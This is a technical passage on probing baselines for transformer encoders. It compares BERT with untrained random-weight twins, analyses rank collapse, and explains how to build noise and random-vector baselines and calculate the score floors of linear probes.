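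The eight trained models all settled close to u = 1.08 and d_C = 117. Most untrained runs ended elsewhere, depending largely on σ. With small weights, u rose and d_C fell, so the tokens of a document became nearly alike. The paper calls this collapse. With large weights, u fell and d_C rose until the documents were hard to tell apart, which the paper calls noise. Of the 156 runs, 58 mostly ended in collapse, 90 in noise and only 8 in the region of the trained models.

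Attention probably explains both outcomes. When the weights are tiny, the queries and keys are close to zero, so each position averages the available values almost equally and receives nearly the same vector as its neighbours. When the weights are large, the softmax concentrates attention on a few arbitrary tokens. According to the paper, the two outcomes are consistent with earlier findings about random transformers, known as rank collapse and entropy collapse.

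The switch from collapse to noise came between σ = 0.014 and 0.04 in family F, but between 0.17 and 0.3 in family G. Random gains probably explain most of this gap. In these models, the gains multiply the input to each sublayer, so at σ = 0.02 the input is about fifty times smaller than with gains of 1. The gain and the first matrix together scale the input by roughly σ². Squaring family G's range gives 0.03 to 0.09, fairly close to family F's.

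The usual default of σ = 0.02 is an awkward choice because it lies inside family F's switching range. At this scale, the 24 runs (eight architectures with three seeds each) typically lay 1.38 powers of ten from their average position, a factor of about 24, compared with 0.085, a factor of about 1.2, for the trained models. Differences in width may be part of the reason. Multiplying a normalised vector of D numbers by a random matrix gives numbers with a spread of about σ√D. For σ = 0.02, this spread is 0.55 at BERT-base's width of 768, 0.78 for the narrowest model in the study and 1.43 for the widest, so the same default can affect two encoders quite differently.

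Probe scores can depend on the initialisation. When *No Training Required* classified questions by type using only random word vectors, accuracy ranged from 59.2% to 72.4% across its initialisation schemes.

A single measurement can make an untrained model look trained. In the later half of the layers of Pythia-1.4B's step-0 checkpoint, 89% of the measured states already fell in the region of the trained models. Almost none did after 256 steps of training, but the vast majority did again by step 512. The movement from layer to layer distinguished step 0 from the trained models. At step 0, each layer changed u and d_C in nearly the same direction as the layer before, as if the states were only passing through the region, whereas those of the trained models had settled there.

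These results may differ for BERT. The eight models normalise the input of each sublayer, but BERT normalises the sum of a sublayer's input and output. Its gains therefore multiply the whole vector, including the part that the residual connection carries. With random gains, the twelve layers of BERT-base would multiply each coordinate by a new random number 24 times, and a few coordinates would probably dominate every vector, so gains of 1 are safer for a twin of BERT. Repeating the measurement with σ halved and doubled would show whether the training difference depends on the scale.

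### Copying one trained property onto random weights

A random twin differs from the pretrained encoder in many ways at once, so the training difference doesn't show which of them matter. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, separated some of them in convolutional networks for images, which apply the same filters to every small patch of an image. They measured how well a linear decoder could reconstruct a layer's input patches X from its output:

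R² = 1 − MSE(X, X̂) / Var(X)

X̂ is the reconstruction and MSE is its mean squared error, so an R² of 1 means the decoder recovers the input perfectly. Spiridonov and colleagues changed the weights of one layer at a time and always gave that layer the same patches from the pretrained network.

Two of their controls use the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix W into three factors:

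W = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are input directions, the columns of U are the matching output directions, and the singular values in Σ are the factors by which W stretches each input direction. Each control is a random layer with one property copied from the pretrained layer. The effect of that property is R²_control − R²_rand, averaged over the layers.

| Property copied | How to build the control | Effect on recoverability |
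|---|---|---|
| Singular values | W = U_rand Σ_pre V_randᵀ | Lower in all 13 networks |
| Singular vectors | W = U_pre Σ_rand V_preᵀ | Higher in 11 of 13 |
| Activation sparsity | Random W, with each channel's bias shifted until the channel is active as often as in the pretrained layer | Lower in all 13 |
| Normalisation parameters | Random W, with the trained scale and shift of batch normalisation | Lower in 9 of the 10 networks that have them |

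Batch normalisation standardises each channel over many examples, unlike BERT's layer normalisation, which works on one vector at a time.

These effects have opposite signs, so they can cancel out. In ResNet50, pretrained and random layers differed in recoverability by only −0.003 on average, although copying the singular vectors raised it by 0.035 and copying either the singular values or the sparsity lowered it by about 0.02.

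Spiridonov and colleagues also set a rule, before looking at the results, for when a control "explains" the difference between pretrained and random layers. Adding up over layers l, the control must remove at least half of the squared difference:

Σ_l (R²_pre(l) − R²_control(l))² / Σ_l (R²_pre(l) − R²_rand(l))² ≤ 0.5

The root-mean-square difference between pretrained and random layers must also be at least 0.02, which excludes networks with hardly any difference to explain. The rule is fairly lenient because it squares the differences, so a control that shrinks every difference by 30% passes.

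No control passed in every network. Activation sparsity explained the difference in AlexNet and SqueezeNet, normalisation parameters in DenseNet121 and EfficientNet-B0, and singular vectors in MobileNetV2. None did in the other four networks trained on ImageNet. In ResNet50, a version of the singular-vector control with equal singular values increased the squared difference to about 3.6 times the original, probably because nothing offset the effect of the singular vectors. Since the researchers scored up to eight controls per network, they treat a pass as consistent with a mechanism, not as proof of it.

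The method of drawing the random weights made little difference. Replacing the default draw with an orthogonal one changed R² by at most 0.014 (root mean square) and never reversed the sign of a network's average difference. This offers only limited reassurance for transformers, because a linear decoder can undo a change in the overall scale of one layer's output, but in a stack of layers that scale also affects attention and the balance between the layer's output and the residual connection.

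Each layer of BERT has query, key, value and output matrices and two feed-forward matrices. A researcher could decompose them one by one, but attention uses the query and key matrices only together. Leaving out the biases, the comparison between positions i and j is:

q_i · k_j = h_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K h_j

It would be better to change W_Q and W_K together than separately. For each head, this means decomposing the product W_Qᵀ W_K, changing one property and splitting the result back into a query and a key matrix. Giving the two matrices separate random singular vectors would preserve the singular values of each matrix but not those of the product, which also depend on how the two sets of singular vectors align. In BERT-base, this product has at most 64 non-zero singular values per head. The value and output matrices also form a product and need the same treatment.

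Activation sparsity has to be defined differently for BERT, because its feed-forward sublayers use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that almost never outputs exactly zero. One option is to count a unit as active when its input to GELU is positive, then shift each unit's bias in the twin until it is active as often as in the pretrained encoder. The normalisation gains and biases are easy to copy, but each applies to a particular coordinate of the hidden state, so copying them makes most sense when the twin also keeps the trained embeddings.

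The researcher must also choose whether to change one layer or the whole stack. Changing one layer and keeping the pretrained layers below it is closest to what Spiridonov and colleagues did, and it isolates that layer's contribution. If the whole stack changes, every layer receives the output of other altered layers, so the effects could build up or cancel out.

### A checklist

- Use the same tokeniser for both networks. It learned its word pieces from text, so even a fully random twin inherits something from data. EPFL's *New preprint* (2024), an announcement from the Swiss university, names tokenisation and aggregation as the main reasons why untrained language models can predict activity in the human language system.
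- Turn dropout off in both networks. In the Hugging Face library, a pretrained model loads with dropout off, but a model built from a configuration file starts with it on.
- Pool in the same way, for example by averaging the pieces of each word, and apply the same exclusions. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* drops the first 16 positions, the last one and any token whose vector is more than eight times the median length, because trained models can have extreme values at a few positions.
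- Run both networks at the same numerical precision. The bfloat16 format keeps only two or three significant digits, which may be too few to separate the vectors of a collapsed twin.
- Draw several twins with different seeds. *Perturbation* (2026) used seven for RoBERTa-large, an encoder similar to BERT, and in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which tests encoders for brain recordings, two draws of the same twin differed by 0.030 on average.
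- Write down what was random: the token, position and segment embeddings, the normalisation after them, and the matrices, gains and biases in the blocks. For each, record the distribution, the scale and the seed, along with the version of the pretrained model.

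## What an untrained encoder already does to its input

The random layers of an untrained encoder pass on most of each token's word and position vectors, and attention adds something close to an average of the whole sentence. A probe trained on the encoder's output can therefore score far above guessing on some properties of the input, and a researcher can largely predict which ones.

A random matrix mostly preserves the relative distances between the vectors it multiplies. At BERT-base's width, a square matrix of default initial weights multiplies the distance between two vectors by about 0.55, and this factor varies by only 2% or 3% from pair to pair. Within a single attention head, which has 64 outputs, it varies by about 9%. The residual connections preserve even more of the input because they bypass the random matrices.

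### One untrained layer in numbers

The following figures come from arithmetic on BERT-base's default settings, not from measurements. They assume all weights are random, dropout is off, and the input is a single segment of 128 different tokens.

The token, position and segment vectors that make up layer 0 all start with the same standard deviation. After layer normalisation, their sum has a standard deviation of 1, so each of the three supplies a third of the variance and has a standard deviation of about 0.58. Because all tokens share the same segment vector, two different tokens already have an average cosine similarity of 1/3. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

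Each entry of a query or key is a sum of 768 products, with a standard deviation of 0.55. An attention score is the sum of 64 products of these entries divided by 8, which gives a standard deviation of 0.55², or about 0.31. Part of this variation comes from the shared segment vector, which shifts all of a query's scores equally. The softmax cancels that shift, so the standard deviation that affects the weights is about 0.25. Uniform attention would give each of the 128 tokens a weight of 0.78%, while a token whose score is one standard deviation above average gets about 0.97%.

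Attention therefore comes close to averaging all 128 tokens. This leaves the segment part unchanged, while the token and position vectors mostly cancel out. The value and output matrices then each multiply the length of the remaining vector by about 0.55.

| Part of a token's vector after the attention sublayer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Its own token vector | 0.58 |
| Its own position vector | 0.58 |
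| The segment vector | 0.58 |
| Added by attention: the segment vector, transformed | 0.18 |
| Added by attention: the average of the 128 token vectors | 0.016 |
| Added by attention: the average of the 128 position vectors | 0.016 |
| Added by attention: departures from a uniform average | 0.006 |

The 0.18 is the same for every token in every single-segment input, so it gives a probe no information. The average of the token vectors depends on the sentence, but it is very weak. Each other word contributes about 0.0014, which is about 1/400 of what the token's own word contributes.

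This average also contains almost no information about word order. It includes the sum of the word embeddings and the sum of the position embeddings, but not which word was in which position. Order affects the result only because attention is slightly uneven and, from the second layer onwards, because the feed-forward sublayers mix each token's word with its position before the next averaging step. The feed-forward sublayer adds a part of about 0.36, calculated from each position's vector alone.

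In exact arithmetic, different sentences would still have different representations, as the injectivity results suggest, but a probe trained on a limited sample can make little use of such small differences. This fits the earlier finding that the representations in random versions of multilingual BERT hardly change when the context is shuffled.

### Why token vectors grow alike

Every layer adds roughly the same vector to all the tokens in a sentence, so their representations become more similar with each layer. In the extreme case they become identical, which researchers call rank collapse because a matrix with identical rows has rank one.

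Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that this happens extremely fast in a network made only of attention sublayers. They measure how far the tokens are from being identical with the residual res(X), which is what remains of the matrix of token vectors X after subtracting the one vector that best fits all of them. For L layers with H heads each, they show that:

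‖res(X_L)‖ ≤ (4βH / √d)^((3ᴸ − 1)/2) × ‖res(X)‖^(3ᴸ)

As before, d is the number of entries in a key, and β is an upper limit on the size of the heads' weights. The exponent 3ᴸ matters most because it means each layer roughly cubes the residual. If the constant in front were 1, a residual of 0.5 would fall to 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 0.00000001 after three.

The cube arises because the differences between tokens enter the calculation three times. If all tokens were identical, their queries would be too, so every position would attend in the same way and receive the same output. Positions attend differently only because tokens differ, and these differences enter the attention weights once through the queries and once through the keys. Multiplying the tokens' differences by these weights adds the third factor.

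The theorem guarantees collapse only when 4βH is smaller than √d and the tokens start out fairly similar. Untrained BERT-base does not meet the first condition, since 4βH is at least 200 by a rough estimate and √d is 8. But Dong and colleagues call their condition pessimistic, and nearly uniform attention would make the tokens alike anyway. They also tested BERT and two related models, ALBERT and XLNet, before and after training, on 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies. All three models collapsed rapidly when they removed the residual connections.

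With residual connections, the output is a sum over many paths through the network, each of which goes through one head or skips attention at every layer. The path that skips attention at every layer carries the original differences between tokens to the output. Dong and colleagues show that, with these connections, there are infinitely many weight settings for which the residual never shrinks, however deep the network is. They do not show whether this happens with typical random weights.

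Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, worked out the typical case. They assume exactly uniform attention, which their simulations support at widths of about 512, and they simplify the feed-forward sublayers to linear ones and leave out layer normalisation. If all tokens start with vectors of equal length, their formulas reduce to:

m_L = gᴸ m₀ / (1 + (gᴸ − 1) m₀), where g = 1 + α²

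In this formula, m is approximately the average cosine similarity between the tokens of a sentence, including each token's similarity to itself. The value and output matrices scale a vector by a factor of α before the residual connection adds it back. For untrained BERT-base, α is 0.31 and m₀ is 0.34, so the average similarity rises to about 0.60 over twelve layers. With α = 1, it would reach 0.80 after three layers and more than 0.999 after twelve.

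Residual connections slow the collapse but don't prevent it, because they preserve the differences between tokens while the part the tokens share keeps growing. Noci and colleagues prove that, for any fixed α, the similarity tends to 1 as depth increases without limit, and they recommend setting α in proportion to 1/√L. For twelve layers, 1/√L is 0.29, close to the α that BERT-base's small default weights happen to give. BERT-large, with 24 layers and a width of 1,024, has an α of 0.41, twice its 1/√L of 0.20. According to the formula, the average similarity in its untrained twin reaches about 0.95 by the last layer. Untrained twins of the two models, drawn with the same initialiser, should therefore look quite different near the top.

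According to *Transformers Get Stable* (2024), feed-forward sublayers with ReLU counteract the drift by making token vectors less alike, and dropout keeps their similarity from reaching 1. Very small initial weights also prevent collapse in models that, like BERT, normalise after the residual connection. Feed-forward sublayers and dropout do little to counteract the drift in an untrained twin of BERT, because BERT uses GELU, which hardly affects the similarity at such small weights (again by arithmetic), and researchers normally switch dropout off when taking measurements.

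High similarity between token vectors doesn't necessarily harm a probe. In single-segment text, most of the shared part comes from the segment vector, which is the same in every sentence, so a linear probe can cancel it with its bias term for each label. Word identity should stay readable until the differences between tokens become too small for the numerical format to represent or for the probe to learn from.

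### Complete collapse with shared weights

ALBERT is an encoder like BERT, except that it applies one layer's weights repeatedly. *Part 1*, the opening post of a 2026 series on the forum LessWrong, compares trained and random-weight versions of ALBERT-base, run for 12 to 48 passes on texts that included the Iliad, Python code and a French novel. It also compares trained and random-weight versions of GPT-2 Large, which has 36 separate layers.

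The main measure is the share of token pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In random-weight ALBERT, it reached 100% by about the third pass on every text. The effective rank, which estimates how many directions the token vectors use, fell to between 1.1 and 1.6, where 1 means that all vectors lie along a single line. Trained ALBERT-base had almost no pairs above 0.9 after 12 passes, the number it was trained with, but its token vectors also collapsed toward a single direction by about the 24th. In random GPT-2 Large, the share levelled off at about 75%, compared with 1% to 16% in the trained version.

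Weight sharing probably explains much of the gap between the two random models. Layers with separate random weights each send the shared part in a new, unrelated direction, whereas repeated passes through the same layer keep amplifying the same directions. By a rough calculation, twelve separate layers multiply the squared length of the shared part by about 3, and twelve passes through the same layer multiply it by about 120. The calculation assumes width 768 and default weights, and leaves out normalisation and the feed-forward sublayers.

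Even so, this calculation gives an average similarity of only about 0.5 after three shared passes, far from the complete collapse in the experiment. The experiment probably used random weights larger than the default. A random ALBERT may therefore not collapse within three layers, and a random BERT is even less likely to.

The experiment also supports the assumption of nearly uniform attention. The experimenters treated each head's attention as a network of links between tokens and calculated how hard it was to split the network into groups. In random ALBERT, every head scored about 0.97, meaning that the tokens attended to one another freely. In trained ALBERT, some heads had low scores, and their tokens attended mostly within their own group.

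*Part 1* concludes that collapse is the architecture's default and that training counteracts it. Both of its comparisons between trained and random versions are consistent with this, but they cover only two models, neither of which is BERT. In trained GPT-2 small, 87% to 97% of token pairs were above 0.9 on ordinary texts, more than in random GPT-2 Large. Training evidently does not always keep tokens far apart, and a random version of one model can't serve as a baseline for another.

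### What random layers can compute

Nearly uniform averaging is only what random layers do with random inputs. With inputs chosen to suit them, they can do much more. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* demonstrates this with two-layer decoder-only models of width 1,024. The researchers froze the random layers and trained only the embeddings and the output layer, which turns the final vectors into predictions. They used four tasks:

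- adding two numbers modulo 199
- finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in the sequence
- adding two ten-digit numbers
- deciding whether a sequence of up to 60 parentheses is balanced

| Task | Embeddings and output layer trained | Only output layer trained | Whole model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 0.4% | 100% |
| Finding a value | 100% | 17.7% | 100% |
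| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 27.3% | 100% |
| Balanced parentheses | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |

The third column is the closest to probing a fully random twin, because the output layer is a linear probe on frozen random layers. On modular addition, this probe reached 47.9% accuracy on the training examples but 0.4% on new ones, about the same as guessing among 199 answers. It had memorised training examples but had not learned to add from the vectors.

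Training the embeddings as well changed this completely. The researchers found that the learned embeddings steer the computation into a few directions in which the random layers happen to perform the required operation. Width matters because a wider random network has more such directions. At width 16, the random models scored only 1.3% on modular addition and 7.5% on finding a value.

Random layers are much worse than trained layers at storing arbitrary facts. The researchers trained models of width 128 to memorise which number went with each pair of numbers. The fully trained model got 80.5% right and stored 2.9 bits per trained parameter, compared with 4.5% and 0.4 bits for the model with random layers.

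These results do not mean that an untrained twin of BERT can do arithmetic, even if it keeps BERT's trained embeddings, because pretraining fitted those embeddings to BERT's trained layers rather than the twin's random ones. The results do show why a researcher must not fine-tune the twin's embeddings on the task being probed. The score would then measure what random layers can do with embeddings adapted to the task, instead of what the twin's vectors contained before fine-tuning.

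In an earlier study, *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) made a similar point with less of the network frozen. They froze GPT-2's attention and feed-forward sublayers. They trained new input and output layers, the position embeddings and the normalisation parameters, which together made up about 0.1% of the network. They compared GPT-2's language-trained weights with random ones on tasks unrelated to language.

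On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the pretrained version classified 68.2% correctly and the random version 61.7%. On nested list operations, such as finding the maximum of several numbers, they scored 38.4% and 34.3%. Both solved a simple logic task perfectly. The largest gap was on recalling long strings of bits, where the pretrained version scored 100% and the random one 75.8%.

At the time, the main interest was in how well language training transferred to images and proteins, but the random scores are more useful for building a baseline. Those scores also have to be compared with a baseline of their own. The random version classified 91.7% of handwritten digits correctly, but Lu and colleagues point out that a linear classifier working directly on the pixels gets about 92%. The random layers apparently added nothing to the input that helped with this task.

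In the study's comparison of architectures, a frozen random recurrent network with twelve layers and no residual connections got only 11.7% of the digits right, barely better than guessing among ten. Adding residual connections recovered much of the lost accuracy. This agrees with the arithmetic for BERT, in which the input reaches the higher layers mainly through the residual connections.

### What an untrained twin should score well on

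The calculations and experiments lead to fairly specific predictions for a twin of BERT-base with all its weights random.

| Property | Prediction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which word is at this position | High at every layer | The residual connections carry the token vector up |
| The token's position | High, given enough examples | Each position has its own vector, though neighbouring positions are no more alike than distant ones |
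| Sentence length | High from an average over all tokens | The average of the position vectors depends on how many there are |
| Labels that mostly depend on the word type, such as parts of speech | Well above guessing | The probe can learn the usual label of each common word |
| Topic | Above guessing from an average over all tokens | The average still reflects which words occur |
| Labels of word types missing from the probe's training data | Close to guessing | A new word's random vector is unrelated to those of similar words |
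| The part of speech of an ambiguous word in its context | Little better than always choosing the word's usual tag | Neighbouring words are hundreds of times fainter than the word itself |
| Which word depends on which | Well below the pretrained encoder | Word types and positions give only partial clues |

Keeping the trained embeddings changes the prediction for unseen word types, because similar words then tend to have similar vectors. It probably also helps with the last row. Cao and colleagues' twin with trained embeddings still did moderately well at dependency parsing, perhaps because many words have a typical partner at a typical distance.

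Word identity is a good first test of any untrained encoder because a probe should be able to recover common words from its vectors. If the probe cannot, the encoder has probably collapsed or the code contains an error. The encoder's scores on other properties would then also be too low, making the effect of training look larger than it is.

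## Building the random-tensor baseline

An untrained encoder's output still depends on the input sentence, so its score is not the lowest a measure can give. Researchers find that lowest score, or floor, by running the measure on random numbers. However, papers use "random baseline" for at least four constructions, some of which contain considerable information about the text.

| Construction | What it keeps | Question |
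|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise: a new random vector for every token or sentence, in place of the layer representation | The shape, plus any statistics the researcher copies | What does the measure give when there is nothing to find? |
| Fixed word vectors: one random vector per word type | Which word is at each position | How high can word identity alone take the score? |
| Random input: noise vectors or random tokens at the bottom of both networks | The weights of each network | Do the two networks differ even without real sentences? |
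| Mismatched pairs: real vectors with the labels of other examples | Everything except the link between vectors and labels | Does the score depend on that link? |

### What each construction removes

Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, compared BERT with random vectors on ten tasks, such as predicting the tense of a sentence's main verb. They averaged the vectors in BERT's last layer to get one vector per sentence, then trained a small neural probe separately on these averages and on random vectors of the same width. The widths have to match because each extra dimension makes it easier for the probe to fit the training data by chance. They trained the probe 50 times per condition and measured AUC, the probability that it ranks an example with a given label above one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The random vectors scored between 0.499 and 0.501 on every task,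 while BERT scored between 0.64 and 0.98.

Fixed word vectors are a much stronger baseline. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) drew one vector per word type from a standard normal distribution. These vectors contain no information about a word's meaning, spelling or context, but a probe can still learn that a particular vector usually goes with the tag "noun". *Examining the rhetorical capacities of neural language models* (2020) uses fixed random vectors and, as a separate, lower baseline, a guesser that outputs the average answer plus a little noise. The guesser did much worse, and the gap between the two shows how much word identity contributes.

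For words missing from the probe's training data, fixed random vectors are no better than fresh noise. In *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020) trained probes to recognise 34 classes of meaning, such as food or location, and tested them on new words. They measured F1, which combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of true cases found. Fixed random vectors scored 0.267, and BERT's own token embeddings scored 0.652. The random vectors' score probably reflects only how common the classes are, and it would have been hard to guess without running the baseline.

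The pretrained encoder and its untrained twin both process random input as they would a real sentence. If they differ just as much on random tokens as on real text, the difference does not depend on language in any interesting sense. Drawing tokens uniformly from BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 would produce mostly rare word pieces, so it is better to shuffle real text, which keeps the word frequencies. Noise vectors at layer 0 are even further than shuffled text from anything the pretrained encoder has processed, so they should at least match the scale of that encoder's own layer 0 vectors.

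Shuffling a text only reorders its static word vectors, whereas BERT would compute new vectors for the shuffled text. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) uses static vectors for this reason. A change in BERT's score after shuffling can therefore come from the lost word order or from the unfamiliar input. The pretrained and untrained encoders also need the same shuffled text.

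Training a probe on mismatched pairs leaves the vectors unchanged. In *Probing Contextual Language Models for Common Ground with Visual Representations*, Ilharco, Zellers and colleagues (2020) trained a probe to map BERT's vector for a noun in a photo caption to visual features of the object in the photo. When tested on kinds of object that were new to it, the probe picked the right candidate out of 1,000 12.0% of the time. They then trained it on mismatched pairs, in which "cat" might go with pictures of dogs and "dog" with pictures of trees. Its accuracy fell to 0.0%, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

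Swapping whole categories leaves a regular pattern, so a probe could still learn to match "cat" with dogs and score well on familiar objects, much as in Hewitt and Liang's control task. Shuffling individual examples gives a safer baseline. A useful variant shuffles vectors only among occurrences of the same word. Each vector then still identifies its word but comes from the wrong sentence, so any clear drop in score comes from losing information about context or position.

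### Matching the noise to the layer

Fresh noise has to come from some distribution, and researchers match it to the real layer to different degrees:

- **Shape alone.** Every number comes from a standard normal distribution.
- **Mean and variance per dimension.** Dimension k gets the value μ_k + σ_k z_k, where z_k is standard normal and μ_k and σ_k are that dimension's mean and standard deviation in the real layer. This reproduces dimensions with unusually large values but treats all dimensions as independent.
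- **Full covariance.** The whole vector is x = μ + Lz, where LLᵀ is the covariance matrix of the real vectors. The noise then varies mostly along the same directions as the layer.

The last option needs a lot of data. A covariance matrix for 768 dimensions has 295,296 distinct entries, and with fewer than 769 vectors, some directions get no variance. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) estimates the mean and covariance from 32,000 real vectors.

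Matching the variance of the real vectors gives a better random baseline than matching their range. Klubička and Kelleher drew each number uniformly between −5.4 and 2.0, the lowest and highest values in BERT's vectors. The average squared value in that range is about 7.5, so a vector of 768 such numbers would have a length of about 76 (the square root of 768 × 7.5), while the real vectors have lengths of 7 to 13. They then rescaled the random vectors, which corrects this mismatch.

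Noise can also match the layer too closely. In another condition, Klubička and Kelleher gave each noise vector the length of the BERT vector it replaced. This noise scored 0.556 on detecting whether a sentence contains two swapped neighbouring words, because BERT's vectors tend to be shorter for sentences with a swap. With random lengths, the score fell to 0.497. A baseline should therefore copy the distribution of vector lengths across the dataset, not the length of each individual vector.

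A random baseline that matches too few properties of the real vectors can make an ordinary layer look special. One example comes from GPT-2 small, a decoder-only model, and involves changing the model's vectors instead of probing them. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's vectors only approximately. Wes Gurnee found that replacing the vectors with their reconstructions changed GPT-2's next-token predictions far more than moving them the same distance in a random direction, which made the reconstruction errors seem pathological. But his random directions were isotropic, meaning equally likely to point anywhere, while real vectors vary much more along some directions than others.

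Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the test with better-matched noise. They moved each vector along the difference between two random draws whose covariance matched that of the real layer. These moves generally changed the predictions about as much as the reconstruction errors did, and at layer 6 the two effects were nearly equal. Most of the apparent anomaly therefore came from the baseline, but not all of it, since the agreement varied considerably between layers.

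They also found a flaw in an earlier attempt at matching, which moved each vector towards a random one. The direction x_random − x_original subtracts part of the original vector, and this subtraction alone had a large effect.

Draws from a normal distribution have no clusters, even with the right covariance, while a real layer may have one for each common word. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) notes that normal draws preserve the correlations in model outputs but lose their separate groups, while random picks from real outputs keep the groups. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) uses differences between real vectors as its strictest random baseline. In Lee and Heimersheim's experiment, however, real and synthetic differences gave almost the same result, so matching the covariance was enough there.

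Matching matters for probes with a weight penalty and for measures based on distances or similarities, such as CKA and matrix entropy. It does not change the floor of a least-squares probe with a bias term and no weight penalty, because the probe can undo any shift or stretch of its inputs by adjusting its weights and bias, as long as no direction is lost.

### The floor for a linear probe

Suppose a linear probe predicts a number, such as a word's depth in a parse tree, from noise with d = 768 dimensions and n = 2,000 training examples. Once their mean is subtracted, the 2,000 targets form a vector that can point in 1,999 independent directions. Least squares can reproduce whatever part of it lies in the 768 directions that the inputs span. Because the inputs are unrelated to the targets, this part contains on average the following share of the variance:

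R² in training = d / (n − 1) = 768 / 1,999 ≈ 0.38

The probe thus fits 38% of the variance with nothing to find. On new examples, its weights only add error, and it does worse than always predicting the mean:

R² on new examples ≈ −d / (n − d − 1) = −768 / 1,231 ≈ −0.62

For large samples, this value becomes −γ/(1 − γ), with γ = d/n, and matches the formulas in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019).

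| Width | Training examples | R² in training | R² on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2,000 | 0.15 | −0.18 |
| 768 | 2,000 | 0.38 | −0.62 |
| 1,024 | 2,000 | 0.51 | −1.05 |
| 768 | 20,000 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| 1,024 | 20,000 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

With 2,000 examples, BERT-base and BERT-large would differ by 0.43 on new examples even if neither contained relevant information, because their widths differ (768 and 1,024). Each model therefore needs its own baseline, and so does each layer if the researcher has reduced the dimensions of some layers or joined several together. With 20,000 examples, the difference almost disappears.

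For labels with two values, the training score can be even more misleading. In 1965, the information theorist Thomas Cover gave a formula from which one can calculate how often a linear probe can separate n random points with coin-flip labels perfectly. Without a bias term, the probability equals that of getting at most d − 1 heads in n − 1 coin tosses:

P(separable) = 2^(1 − n) × Σ C(n − 1, k), summed over k from 0 to d − 1

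Here C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k tosses out of n − 1. The probability is exactly one half when n = 2d, which is 1,536 examples for BERT-base. With 100 fewer examples it is above 99%, and with 100 more it is below 1%. A probe can therefore score perfectly on 1,400 training examples even when the vectors carry no information about the labels, and it would then get only about half of new examples right.

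Regularisation, which penalises large weights, changes these floors. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) probes modern language models with ridge regression, which has the solution:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

X contains the vectors, Y the labels and W the probe's weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For standard normal noise with 768 dimensions and 2,000 examples, a λ of 2,000 lowers the training R² from 0.38 to about 0.26 and raises the R² on new examples from −0.62 to about −0.09. With a λ of 20,000, the two values are about 0.06 and −0.003. The best λ grows as the real signal gets weaker. With no signal, the best λ is infinite, and the probe always predicts the mean.

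Choosing λ on validation data should therefore give a floor close to zero. With a fixed λ, noise at the wrong scale gives the wrong floor, because doubling every vector has the same effect on the predictions as dividing λ by four.

### What a floor of zero shows about an estimator

Peters, Ruder and Smith (2019), in *To Tune or Not to Tune?*, ran a similar check on an estimator of mutual information. They averaged BERT-base's vectors over each input and estimated how much information each layer's averages gave about labels such as the sentiment of film reviews. To test the estimator, they paired both these averages and random representations with random labels. The estimate was zero every time. Earlier estimators, from the study by Saxe and colleagues, gave values above zero in the same tests.

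A binning estimator can fail this test. If every vector falls in its own bin, the bin number identifies the example and therefore its label, even if the label came from a coin toss. The estimate is then one bit, though the true value is zero.

Peters and colleagues' estimate of zero shows that their estimator did not count chance patterns as information at that width and sample size. But an estimator that always returned zero would give the same result, so this does not show that theirs can detect information that is present. This is a real concern because, with the true labels, their estimates for pretrained BERT were also close to zero at every layer, except for a small value for film reviews at the last layer. Yet linear probes on the same kind of averages generally did better at higher layers, which would be hard to explain if no layer contained any information about the labels.

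A probe's accuracy on new examples sets a minimum for the true mutual information. For 80% accuracy on a balanced two-way task, that minimum is 0.28 bits. The near-zero estimates for pretrained BERT are therefore weak evidence that its layers lack the information. Peters and colleagues got much higher estimates after fine-tuning, so the estimator could detect some signals, perhaps only those that dominate the vectors.

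Testing the estimator's sensitivity requires data with a known signal. For example, a researcher can take 768-dimensional standard normal noise, then add 1 to the first coordinate for one label and subtract 1 for the other. With balanced labels, the true mutual information is about 0.49 bits, and the best possible classifier gets 84% right. If the estimator returns zero on this data, with as many examples as in the real experiment, its zeros for BERT are very weak evidence that the layers lack information about the labels.

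### Why beating noise is weak evidence

A layer can score above fresh noise just by encoding word identity. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues tagged parts of speech without a neural network, using a dictionary built from the labels in the training data. It got 86% right in English, 87% in Finnish and 72% in Marathi. It also got 68% right in English when naming the grammatical relation between two words. So if a probe can recover common words from a layer, that layer should score far above noise on these tasks, including layers of an untrained twin.

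Fixed random vectors can do well on harder tasks too, if the model on top of them can combine words. *Contextual Embeddings* (Arora, May and colleagues, 2020) compared random vectors with frozen BERT vectors by training a network on top of each. On recognising names, BERT scored 94.8 and the random vectors scored 9.1 points less. On several sentence classification tasks, the gap was between 5 and 10 points. These networks were much more powerful than a linear probe and could learn to use context themselves, so the small gaps are weak evidence of how much context BERT's vectors contain.

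Averaging has a similar effect without any training. When Zhao and colleagues replaced a new word's random vector with the average of the random vectors in its sentence, F1 rose from 0.267 to 0.630. The new word's own vector was useless, but the probe had been trained on many of the surrounding words, and a word like "speak" suggests that the name of a language is nearby. BERT's best layer reached almost 0.85, about 0.58 above the score with new random vectors. Averaging achieves more than half of that gain using only which words occur in the sentence.

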